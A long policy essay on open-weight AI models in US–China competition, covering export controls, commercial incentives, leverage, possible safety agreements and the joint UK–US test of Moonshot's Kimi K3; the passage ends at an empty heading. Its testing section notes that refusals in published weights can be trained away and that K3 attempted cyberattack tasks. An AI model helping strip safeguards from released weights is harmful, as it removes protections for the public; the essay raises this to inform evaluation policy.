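President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI asked the Commerce Department to study open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) received 332 public comments and published its conclusions in July 2024. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act. It also noted that if other countries kept publishing strong models, the risks would persist whatever the United States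 did. Some commenters argued that the constitutional right to free speech protects the publication of weights, which could make any restriction hard to defend in court.

NTIA wanted the government to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open one matching it. Restrictions work best during that period, because afterwards anyone can download a model with the ability. When NTIA wrote this, American companies made many of the strongest open models. Chinese companies now make many of them, so restricting American developers can't extend the runway by much.

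In January 2025 another part of the department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued what the law firm Steptoe calls the first export controls on model weights. Companies would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, with exceptions for allies. According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), the bureau would normally have refused licences for China. Published weights were exempt, so a company that was refused a licence to send a model to a customer in Beijing could still have posted the same files online for everyone.

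The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open model, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025). This applied the reasoning about gaps to closed models, since controlling a model protects little once a better one is freely available. The announcement did not limit the comparison to American open models, so a strong Chinese release could have ended controls on some American closed models.

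The threshold was a poor guide to which models performed best. The bureau treated the amount of computation used in training as a reasonable proxy for performance, but DeepSeek's V3 rivalled GPT-4o after training with about a thirtieth of the threshold amount.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Its AI Action Plan encouraged open release that July. The administration has since been stricter with closed models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The government could not have withdrawn published weights this way.

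In August the White House showed companies a framework for testing new models before release. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that developers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking capabilities would voluntarily submit them to the government, but that American open-weight models were exempt. The administration had no plans to publish the framework, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026).

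This exemption does little harm while American open models are no better than Chinese ones. It would matter if a company published a model well ahead of China's, because the government would have most reason to test that model before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) cites people familiar with the framework who said open models might face review later if they achieved a breakthrough. Such a review would help only if officials learned of the breakthrough before the developer published the weights.

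### The same argument against slowing down

Companies also cite competition with China as a reason to oppose slowing AI development in general. In an August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg wrote that any policy that delayed American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models race ahead, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). His warning covers both closed and open models, but the two cases differ.

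An American company that is six months ahead of Chinese developers would keep that lead if a law forbade it to publish its weights, because it could still use the model, sell access to it and start on the next one. If a law instead delayed development of its next model by a month and Chinese developers kept their pace, the lead would shrink to five months. It might shrink by less if those developers depend on distilling American models, because they would also have to wait for the new one.

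Qwen's success against Llama shows which free models developers choose, but it is weak evidence of whether China would overtake the United States if American companies trained their next closed models more slowly. Someone who mainly worries about losing the American lead could oppose a slowdown and also want the best weights kept closed, without contradicting themselves.

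## What does a country gain or lose by giving its models away?

Open release has brought China many users and considerable prestige, but little control over the people who use its models. China's surest gains are at home, where companies build on one another's releases. It gives up some revenue, because companies that download a model usually pay its developer nothing. It also gives up the power to withdraw a model later, because neither the developer nor the Chinese government can switch off a downloaded copy. The US government used that power over two closed American models in June 2026, which gave foreign customers a reason to want their own copies of model weights.

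### Improvements that come back

A company that starts from a published model can skip the most expensive stage of training. Luong describes the result as a feedback loop, in which each release becomes the starting point for the next. For example, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, fine-tuned a Qwen model to describe videos, and its version became one of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face in late 2025. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper for the Indian policy institute Takshashila, quotes the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who founded 01.AI. Lee compares Chinese laboratories to a study group whose members all learn from each other's public work.

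The original developer may gain much less than the group does. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said in August 2025 that publishing weights helps to find customers but doesn't help to improve the base model. A law start-up that trains Moonshot's Kimi for legal work doesn't have to share its data or improved weights with Moonshot. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, trained Kimi K2.5 further on code and sells the result as Composer 2. It did publish a technical report, which Moonshot's engineers can read.

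Methods and software flow back more readily than improved weights do. DeepSeek took up Moonshot's work on the Muon optimiser, for instance, but Moonshot could have published that work without releasing a model. Supporters of open weights also argue that outsiders help find security problems, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*. The developer can fix those problems in its next version.

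Luong adds a second loop, in which factories use cheap open models and produce data that improves later models. In one factory in Guangdong, AI trained on camera data cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved more than 1 million yuan ($140,000) a year. This shows that AI can help a factory, but not that the factory's data reached a model developer. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, complained in 2025 that China's good data was "fragmented and scattered". A factory could also use a cheap closed model, so this loop doesn't depend on giving weights to foreigners.

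### Developers, clouds and chips

Every company that adopts a model adds to the tools, documentation and working habits around it. Policy Circle's *China's AI strategy is built for the world beyond America* argues that adoption can lead to sales of Chinese cloud services, chips and engineering. But Meta had the largest following among open-weight developers in the summer of 2024 and lost that lead to Qwen within about a year. Programs such as vLLM run models from many developers, so someone who learned to work with Llama could use most of the same skills on Qwen, and could later switch to an American model in the same way.

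Alibaba has the best chance of turning users into cloud customers. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, expects open models to increase demand for training and running AI. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34% in the year to the September 2025 quarter, and its revenue from AI products more than doubled. Kotasthane and colleagues credit much of this to developers who build on Qwen. But demand for AI computing was rising almost everywhere, and the totals don't show how much of the growth came from Qwen's users. Tsai has also said that companies that only make models struggle to earn money from open source.

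A published model gives chipmakers a stable design to write software for. They have to write special software for each new kind of attention or expert layer, and the effort is worthwhile when many customers run the same design. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) lists this benefit among Beijing's reasons for supporting open weights. Huawei could probably get a private copy of any Chinese model it needed, so publication matters more to smaller chip companies. Users outside China don't have to run the models on Chinese chips. When DeepSeek published its MegaMoE software, it released the version for Nvidia chips.

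### Political influence

In War on the Rocks, Owen Daniels of CSET calls open models an overlooked Chinese strategy for soft power, or influence through attraction rather than pressure. Tech Policy Press suggests that people who build on Chinese technology might come to view China more favorably. This is plausible, but download counts can't test it because they don't show what users think of China or how their governments vote at the United Nations.

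A cheap model can win customers in a country that remains suspicious of its maker, as in India. Indian start-ups are moving to Chinese models to save money, and one investor quoted by Nikkei Asia put the saving at "an order of magnitude". But Constantin (2026) reports in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* that Sarvam, a laboratory with backing to build a national Indian model, met a backlash in November 2026 for reselling DeepSeek.

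### A rival's profits

A free model limits what anyone can charge for a similar one. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored the same on an index of AI ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 $4.81. Kyle Chan estimates in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that Chinese models offer about 90% of the capability of American ones at a fraction of the cost, and thinks this is starting to challenge the business logic of OpenAI and Anthropic. If those companies earned less, they would have less to spend on their next models.

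So far the damage looks small. Airbnb runs a customer assistant on Qwen that handles about 80,000 conversations a day. Suppose each conversation takes 10,000 tokens. At $0.70 per million tokens, the average that American companies paid for closed models in Menlo's September survey, Airbnb would spend

80,000 × 10,000 × 365 × $0.70 / 1,000,000 ≈ $204,000 a year

Even if the true number of tokens were ten times as high, the bill would be about $2 million, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google take in $122.7 billion a year from companies' use of AI. Cursor is a more serious loss for the three companies. Its parent, Anysphere, says Composer 2 performs comparably to their top models at a fraction of the cost, according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. Each customer who chooses Composer 2 may therefore buy less from them.

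Low prices hurt Chinese developers too. Kotasthane and colleagues think the Chinese strategy is partly meant to push prices down, but they accept that American laboratories can still charge a premium.

### What the developer gives up

At the average open-model price of $0.13 per million tokens, Airbnb's assistant would earn a hosting company about $38,000 a year. Alibaba gets none of that money, but it probably hasn't lost a sale either, because Airbnb might never have sent its guests' messages to a Chinese company's servers. Counting every download as a lost customer would therefore greatly exaggerate the revenue a developer gives up.

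A developer with the best model gives up much more by releasing its weights than a developer with a weaker one. In March 2024, before Moonshot published Kimi's weights, Yang said that open-sourcing a leading model would probably be irrational and that laggards were the ones likely to do it. If the third-best model in a market would attract few paying customers, its developer loses little by giving it away and may get noticed.

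Releasing a model's weights also helps competitors. Anysphere got the result of Moonshot's most expensive training without repeating it, and other Chinese laboratories can do the same. The releasing country's army can conveniently run the model offline, but so can every other army. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes a Chinese military project that called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. Beijing could have obtained closed models for that purpose, but a foreign army could not.

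The state also loses a diplomatic tool. In a dispute with another country, Chinese officials could stop future releases, but they could not deny that country a model already published.

### Three American companies

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months examining how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere use Chinese models. In their November 2026 report, they warn that American businesses are becoming dependent on these models, but the details support a narrower conclusion.

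Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. Besides the assistant, it uses one of them to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb and DoorDash both told the committees that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none. This is some evidence against the theory that free models lead to cloud sales, because one of Qwen's best-known foreign users has brought Alibaba no income.

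DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. The count includes any family that had cost at least $5,000 to run, so DoorDash may have spent as little as $125,000 in total and may not rely heavily on each one. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model, which it had built into a larger system, could take up to six months. It could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

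A six-month delay is significant, but DoorDash could keep running the old model while it worked on the replacement, so deliveries would continue even if a Chinese developer withdrew its support. The delay would hurt if DoorDash had to stop using the model at once, which is more likely to happen because of an American ban or the discovery of a serious flaw than because of a decision by the Chinese government.

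Cursor's case is mainly about disclosure. The committees found that the Chinese origin of Composer 2 became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Anysphere, which SpaceX bought in August, told the committees it "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". Constantin notes that the company gave no decision or timetable. Since Composer 2 is Cursor's flagship, replacing its base model would take more work than most of DoorDash's switches, though again Anysphere could keep selling the current version in the meantime.

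### Where leverage could come from

A developer has almost no control over weights that someone has already downloaded, but it can influence what the user does next in three ways.

China's first option is to withhold updates. An old model keeps working, but it lacks information about recent events and falls behind its competitors. How much this matters depends on what Kotasthane and colleagues call the "compensation delay", the time other countries' developers would need to fill the gap. If they needed only a few months, China would lose users and gain no bargaining power. If they needed 12 to 18 months, Beijing could bargain with access, especially in developing countries that had built on Chinese models. For large programming models, the delay now looks short because Amazon's Ergo already comes close to Kimi K3.1 Pro.

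A second route is for a developer to attach stricter licence terms to its next model, as Moonshot did with K3, but companies can go on using an earlier version under the terms it came with. Stricter terms work best against large cloud companies, which have reputations to protect and are easy to sue. They are harder to enforce against a small firm running a private copy, because the developer would have difficulty finding it.

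A company has the most control over users when it hosts the model itself. A Chinese company can cut off its API customers instantly, just as Anthropic can. Kotasthane and colleagues describe how Alibaba might stop publishing its best models and move dependent users to a paid service. This would work only if those users would rather pay than switch, a condition they judge is "not yet met". They compare the models with solar panels, which China never stopped exporting even when it dominated the market, because its profits depended on selling them everywhere.

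### Huawei and Android

A House committee warned about Huawei's network equipment in 2012, but small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. The committees' comparison of that equipment with Chinese models fairly describes how a product spreads. It fits less well after adoption, because a phone company needs its supplier for years after the purchase, while users of an open-weight model can keep running their copy without the developer.

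| Product | What the customer holds | What the supplier can withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei network equipment | The hardware | Software updates, spare parts, repairs and remote maintenance |
| Android | The free core software | Google's app store and other services |
| Downloaded Chinese model | The complete weights | Future versions and support |
| Closed American model | Nothing | All access, at once |

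Policy Circle prefers the comparison with Android, Google's operating system for phones. Google gives away the core software but keeps its power through the app store and other apps, which it licenses separately. In 2019, American export restrictions forced Google to stop supplying those apps for new Huawei phones. Huawei could still use the free software, but its phone sales outside China fell sharply because customers there wanted the app store.

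Chinese models have no equivalent of the app store yet. Airbnb, for example, needs nothing from Alibaba to keep its assistant running. The most likely equivalent is the software that turns a model into an agent by controlling what it can see, remember and do. A Mozilla report cited by Kotasthane and colleagues argues that profits are moving to this software. But an agent often needs its user's passwords and permission to act, and foreign companies may be slower to trust a Chinese supplier with those than to download its model.

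### The order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The order applied to foreign nationals living in the United States and to Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, according to Fortune (2026). SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) adds that it made no exception for citizens of allied countries.

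The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*). Access returned the next day. The models had been unavailable for almost 19 days, or about 5% of a year. Cloud companies commonly promise business customers no more than 0.1% downtime, which is less than nine hours a year.

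Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only days before, so few customers can have come to depend on it. For a foreign buyer, the way the government acted is probably more worrying than the length of the interruption. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes a secret letter, issued without warning, that in effect withdrew a technology worldwide. It also treats as unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a question from abroad. A bank in Frankfurt or Seoul therefore couldn't have foreseen the order by reading the rules, and can't predict when another might come.

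The order strengthened the argument for open weights, but there is little sign that it created the demand for Chinese open models. Chinese models had led OpenRouter's weekly rankings since about the beginning of May, and India's start-ups were switching to them to save money. A downloaded American model would also protect a buyer from Washington. In July the House Select Committee on China acknowledged part of the problem when it argued that companies should not have to choose between "expensive or restricted U.S. models" and Chinese open ones.

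### How much influence is it worth?

Researchers at two Washington institutions think the United States should take the Chinese approach seriously. In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) of CSET recommend more support for American open models, incentives for permissive licences and a recalibration of export controls to counter the influence China hopes to gain by spreading its technology. Williams, at CSIS, similarly warns about the American bet on the most advanced models.

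Sceptics can reply that the qualities that make an open model popular also stop its maker from profiting from it. Anyone can copy it, run it on an American cloud, improve it privately and replace it when something better appears. Tech Policy Press sums up the benefits so far as "good vibes, exposure, and maybe still a path to revenue". Stanford HAI is also uncertain whether Chinese developers' business strategies are viable in the long term. The House committees' own evidence mostly fits this view, since two of the three companies paid nothing and DoorDash could stop using most of its Chinese models almost immediately.

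China can still benefit from its open models, even if they earn it no money and it can't cut off access to them, because they weaken American leverage. If Washington threatened to cut a country off from Claude and GPT, companies there could move much of their work to Kimi or Qwen on their own computers. The threat would keep some force while the closed models were better, particularly in work where a few months' lead matters.

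## Do downloadable models stand in the way of US–China agreements on AI risk?

Open weights are an obstacle mainly to agreements meant to keep other people from gaining a dangerous capability. The two governments could report accidents to each other, or promise to keep humans in charge of military decisions, even if their companies published every model. They have so far agreed to a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, neither of which requires limits on release. An agreement to prevent misuse by criminals or terrorists would have to take effect before a developer publishes the weights, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

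### What an agreement can bind

Governments carry out agreements by giving orders to companies they control. Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed in 2027 to withdraw every model that can build a complete cyberattack. Anthropic could switch off its models for everyone, as it did in June 2026. Z.ai could stop selling access to GLM-5.3 and delete the official files, but everyone who had downloaded the model would still have it. Hall describes this as the limit of an approach that relies on developers keeping control, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*.

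The two governments could still order hosting companies on their territory to remove a published model, but a criminal group could run it on its own hardware, and hosts in third countries could keep offering it. The agreement also wouldn't bind developers elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, which might later develop and publish a model with the same skill.

### What a 90-day delay would achieve

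Suppose an American company finishes a model with a new cyberattack skill and waits 90 days before selling it. Britain's AI Security Institute estimates that open models are four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills. The table counts months from the day the company finishes the model, and assumes that without the 90-day wait it would start selling the model that day.

| Who waits 90 days | American model on sale | Open Chinese model with the same skill |
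|---|---|---|
| Nobody | month 0 | months 4–7 |
| American company; Chinese developers work independently | month 3 | months 4–7 |
| American company; Chinese developers need its model's outputs | month 3 | months 7–10 |
| Both companies; Chinese developers work independently | month 3 | months 7–10 |

If Chinese developers work independently, the American delay does not postpone the open model, though it can still be useful if security teams have the American model in the meantime. If Chinese developers depend on distilling American models, the delay holds them back too. They probably depend on distillation to some extent. Even if both sides wait, the skill becomes available to everyone about three months later than it otherwise would. Keeping it out of circulation permanently would require both sides, and every other developer that reached it, to withhold it.

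Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a different kind of delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants American law to limit how fast companies use AI to build more advanced AI, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next. This would delay the next American model rather than the sale of the current one. If each wait delayed American developers by a full three months and Chinese developers kept their pace, one wait would cut a lead of four to seven months to between one and four months, and a second would leave at most one month. The lead would actually shrink by less, since researchers could do other work during each wait.

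According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei responds to this worry by arguing that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. He asks Congress to pass three bills, including the AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. On these figures, the lead is long enough for one delay, but repeated delays would require either chip controls that lengthen the lead or a Chinese developer that also waits.

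### What the governments have said

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in September 2026, and China's commerce ministry called their talks the two countries' first dialogue on AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the American side proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

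President Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. The Chinese foreign ministry's list of outcomes, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), puts AI seventh of eight. The two sides agreed to hold an AI Dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House published almost the same text but called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). President Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and his administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Neither text mentions open weights or defines an incident.

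Downloadable models may have come up indirectly. Asia Times (2026) expected intellectual property protection to be near the top of the agenda, and the main intellectual property dispute in AI is over distillation by Chinese companies that publish their models. The leaders' public remarks did little to clarify whether the subject came up. On the morning of the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later Xi, standing next to him, said that AI must always be "under human control".

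The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without discussing its definition. Given how his administration uses the term, he could have meant today's models or far more powerful future ones. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump gave no details of the agreed guardrails, while China again referred to human control in its account. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that this appeared in no written statement.

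There is no public sign that Trump and Xi discussed open weights in Shenzhen. Chips were a much more visible obstacle. Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests in September, but Washington tightened them just before the November meeting. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute was still unresolved afterwards.

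The White House signed a voluntary accord with six American companies in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. These measures could make a company more careful before it releases a model, but they can't control what other people do with published weights.

### Limits on release or fair access

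In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Amodei denied ever wanting to ban open weights and called harmless open models a public good. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. These tests would limit release if failing them has any consequence. He accepts that they would have to be global, so "even the CCP would need to be on board".

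He says less about this in his November essay. He restates a plan in which the United States seeks coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and he welcomes the incident channel. The plan doesn't mention open weights, and none of the five principles he lists for American law is specifically about them. However, a testing law that left out open models would miss the ones nobody can withdraw after release.

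The export controls in Amodei's plan make it hard for Beijing to accept. His first essay on pacing, in September, also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and to crack down on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry rejected the plan, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. A Chinese developer might reasonably object to withholding its weights, which win it users abroad, under an agreement designed to keep it behind.

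Chinese officials present openness as a matter of fairness. An account affiliated with the state broadcaster, quoted by Lim and Wen, called for "another order" built on pooled effort and open source. Some researchers seem to hold this view independently of the government. In a blog post translated by Zhang (2026) in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, the DeepSeek engineer Liu Shengyu argues that everyone should have open, cheap access to the most advanced AI, and that Anthropic and OpenAI can't be trusted to provide it. He also recognizes the dangers of competition, writing that he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race".

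Countries that depend on others for AI have a similar concern. Pakistan, a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". The complaint has some force because Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in such measures. They sell closed models and, as Roytburg points out, could meet demanding test requirements more easily than small companies. But fair access doesn't require publishing everything, and China's own 2025 plan for AI governance makes an exception for sensitive technology.

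The fear of misuse by third parties could make agreement easier, because a terrorist with a downloaded model threatens both countries. Amodei thinks limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons is possible for this reason. At the Security Council he proposed a ban on using AI to make such weapons, then ways for governments to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system. Chinese academics have been hopeful about cooperation more generally. After the leaders' May summit in Beijing, a centre at Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects "promising".

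Each government would prefer that nobody publish a model able to help design a pandemic virus, but if the other is going to publish one anyway, a government that holds back its own loses users and protects nobody. Game theorists would call this an assurance problem, because each side needs confidence that the other will comply, but neither gains by cheating, although it might in an arms race. Cyber skills fit this description less well because both governments want them for their own use. Defenders also benefit from open models, as Hugging Face did when it used GLM-5.2 to analyse an attack.

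An agreement would also need different terms for the two dangers. Delaying a model's release by a few months gives software companies time to repair flaws. Amodei argues that defences against a new virus would take years even in the best case, so the same delay would achieve little for a model that could help make one. The developer would have to withhold that model or remove the dangerous knowledge before publishing it.

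### Possible terms, and the case of Kimi K3

The joint test of Kimi K3 by the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, is the closest thing to a working precedent. They report that Moonshot launched K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes published their results on 23 July, and the weights came out on 27 July, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). The institutes therefore had a week to test the model, which left four days to act on the results before the weights were released.

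The episode shows that two Western governments can assess a Chinese model without a treaty before its developer releases the weights, as long as the developer offers the model as a service first. It doesn't show what would happen after a bad result. K3 was well behind the best American models, and no agreement obliged Moonshot to wait for the findings or act on them.

A formal rule on testing would need to give testers more time and better access. The institutes could run only a selection of cyber tests because of how K3 was hosted, and they reported nothing on biology. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack tasks, so the testers could see what it was able to do. A model that refused would have been harder to judge, since anyone with the weights can later train the refusals away. Testers need the weights before release so that they can remove the refusals themselves.

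No company will want to hand unreleased weights to a rival government. Each country could instead test its own developers' models before release, using an agreed method, and record a hash of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. After publication, the other country could check that the files match and repeat the tests. Nobody outside the company can do this with a closed model, so a testing agreement would be easier to verify for open models. But this check would uncover cheating only when it was too late to withdraw the weights.

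Testing is of little use unless the two governments agree on what result counts as dangerous. K3 would pass if the limit were gaining full control of a target in ExploitBench, which it never did in 41 tasks, but it would fail if the limit were completing the simulated attack on a company network even once, which it did in one of ten attempts. A model that completes that attack a tenth of the time on average would still pass about 35% of ten-attempt tests by chance (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The governments would have to agree in advance on the tasks, the number of attempts and the computing budget, and replace tasks as developers learned them.

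A required delay between opening a hosted service and releasing the weights would be simpler to monitor, because both dates are public. For K3 the gap was 11 days. A 90-day delay would give defenders more time and let the developer see how people misuse the model while it can still block them. It would also be hard on a company as short of chips as Moonshot, because other hosts can't take on some of its customers until they have the weights. An agreement could let approved hosts run the model during the delay, though each extra copy would make a leak more likely.

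Incident reporting is the least demanding measure for either side, and the two governments have already agreed to it in principle. It works best for closed models, because their developers can see what customers ask for. The Decoder notes that laboratories know from their usage data that people already attempt cyber and biological attacks with closed models. Moonshot has no such data when K3 runs on someone else's machine, so reports about open models would have to come from hosts, victims and investigators, who may be in neither country. After the autumn's attacks on South Korean banks, which reportedly involved a DeepSeek model, the people with the evidence were in Seoul, and South Korea is not part of the channel between Washington and Beijing.

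## Will Chinese developers keep releasing their best models?

The five best-known Chinese developers had published the weights of most of their flagship models by December 2026, though Moonshot and Z.ai each held back the weights of an important model for a while after launching it. Chinese officials considered limits on foreign access during the summer, but the export rules they proposed in October would still let companies publish weights with little more than a filing. Commercial pressure is probably the greater threat to open release, because a company that catches up with the American leaders has more paying customers to lose by publishing its weights.

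### What each company has published

| Developer | Published flagships | Examples sold only as a service | Wait between launch and weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3, R1, V4-Pro | None since V3 | None for R1 | MIT since R1 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3, Qwen3.5-397B | Qwen3-Max (2025) | None for Qwen3 | Apache 2.0 for Qwen3 |
| Moonshot | K2, K2.5, K3, K3.1 Pro | Kimi k1.5 (January 2025) | 11 days for K3 | Modified MIT for K2; stricter for K3 |
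| Z.ai | GLM-4.5, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 | GLM-4-Plus (2024) | Security partners had GLM-5.3 first | MIT for GLM-4.5 |
| MiniMax | M1, M2, M2.1 | abab 6.5 (2024) | None for M1 | MIT for M2 |

DeepSeek has been the most consistent in releasing its best models. It put all 1.6 trillion weights of V4-Pro on Hugging Face under the MIT License. Alibaba gave away smaller Qwen models in 2025 but sold the largest, Qwen3-Max, only as a service. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), from the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, refers to an open version of the newer Qwen3.8-Max, so Alibaba may have become more open since then.

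Baidu, one of the largest Chinese developers, by contrast released ERNIE 4.5 openly in 2025 but kept its later ERNIE 5.0 closed. Chinese companies decide whether to release each model openly, so an open release doesn't guarantee that the next one will be open too.

Of the five developers in the table, only Moonshot has clearly tightened its terms for large commercial users, in the K3 licence of July 2026. DeepSeek kept the MIT License for V4-Pro that year, so Moonshot's change isn't yet a general trend.

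A developer can also keep customers to itself by delaying the release of a model's weights. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was in wide use by November, so K3 was the company's newest model for about four months. The 11-day wait for K3's weights took up less than a tenth of that time. A 90-day wait would have taken up three-quarters of it, and users would have received the weights shortly before a better model replaced K3. A company could make its releases much less useful this way without announcing that it had given up on open weights.

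### Earning money from a free model

Most of these companies sell access to the same models they give away, through subscriptions and APIs. Alibaba can also rent out computers, and Moonshot's new licence lets it ask other hosts for a share of their income. Whether publishing pays depends on how many extra users it attracts and how many of them become customers. A rough formula for the effect on income is

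income if open / income if closed = g × q × (s + f × (1 − s))

Here g is the factor by which total use grows after publication, q is the new price as a fraction of the old one, s is the share of use that stays on the developer's own service, and f is the fraction of other hosts' income that they pay the developer.

Suppose publication halves the price (q = 0.5), the developer keeps a fifth of the use (s = 0.2), and other hosts pay it nothing. Total use of a little-known company's model might grow twentyfold, which would double the company's income. A market leader already has most of the customers it could hope for, so use of its model might only triple, and it would lose 70% of its income.

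| | No fee from hosts | Hosts pay 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Little-known company (g = 20) | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Market leader (g = 3) | 0.3 | 0.54 |

These numbers are invented, but the difference between the two companies doesn't depend much on them. Terms like K3's make releasing a model openly more profitable for a follower and less costly for a leader. But in this example the leader would have to charge hosts about 58% of their income to break even, and few hosts would accept that. Moonshot's founder made a similar point in 2024, saying that laggards were the ones likely to publish their models.

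The formula leaves out the chip shortage, which lowers the cost of publishing for Chinese companies. Moonshot did not have the capacity to serve all of K3's customers, so it lost little when other hosts served the rest. This reason for openness would weaken if Chinese companies had more chips.

Stock listings will put more pressure on these companies to earn money. MiniMax is already listed in Hong Kong. Nanfengchuang reports that Moonshot has finished its last private funding round and will list there in the first quarter of 2027. Shareholders may ask why a company gives its most expensive product to competitors, although a popular open model can also be the reason they invested.

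DeepSeek long depended on its parent hedge fund for money, but in October it reportedly raised $15 billion from Tencent and the battery maker CATL (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). At the rate it earned revenue in the first seven months of 2026, DeepSeek would need more than 120 years to take in that much. It can now afford to keep giving its models away for some time, but it also has outside investors who expect a return, which the hedge fund is not publicly known to have required.

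### The summer talks

In June and early July 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report citing three unnamed sources, says the talks covered both closed and more open models. One source said officials had also considered treating the leak or theft of AI technology as a national security offence and restricting who could invest in AI start-ups. The participants had not settled the scope of any limits, which might apply only to future models.

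Reuters could not learn how such limits would work, but pointed to a discussion among Chinese legal experts in May. According to a summary in an official journal of the Supreme People's Court, the experts proposed different rules for different levels of risk. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file paperwork, while more advanced technology would go through a security review. The government would bar developers from publishing the most sensitive frontier models, or restrict them to use within China. No ministry has adopted the proposal.

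Two of Reuters' sources said officials were deeply worried about Anthropic's Mythos, which could find flaws in Chinese software. This worry could lead China either to keep a comparable model secret for its own use or to want strong open models that Chinese companies could use to defend themselves.

Nine days after the report, President Xi encouraged open source in a public speech, and some observers took this as a decision in favour of open weights. Tech Policy Press disagrees, because Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable. On this reading, the government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them. It can stop a release, so it evidently did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

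The article also argues that fear of dissidents is unlikely to lead Beijing to restrict open models, because China already monitors online communication closely and the most capable models can require hardware costing millions of dollars. It presents cyberattacks on Chinese interests as a more plausible reason for a change of policy.

### The October draft

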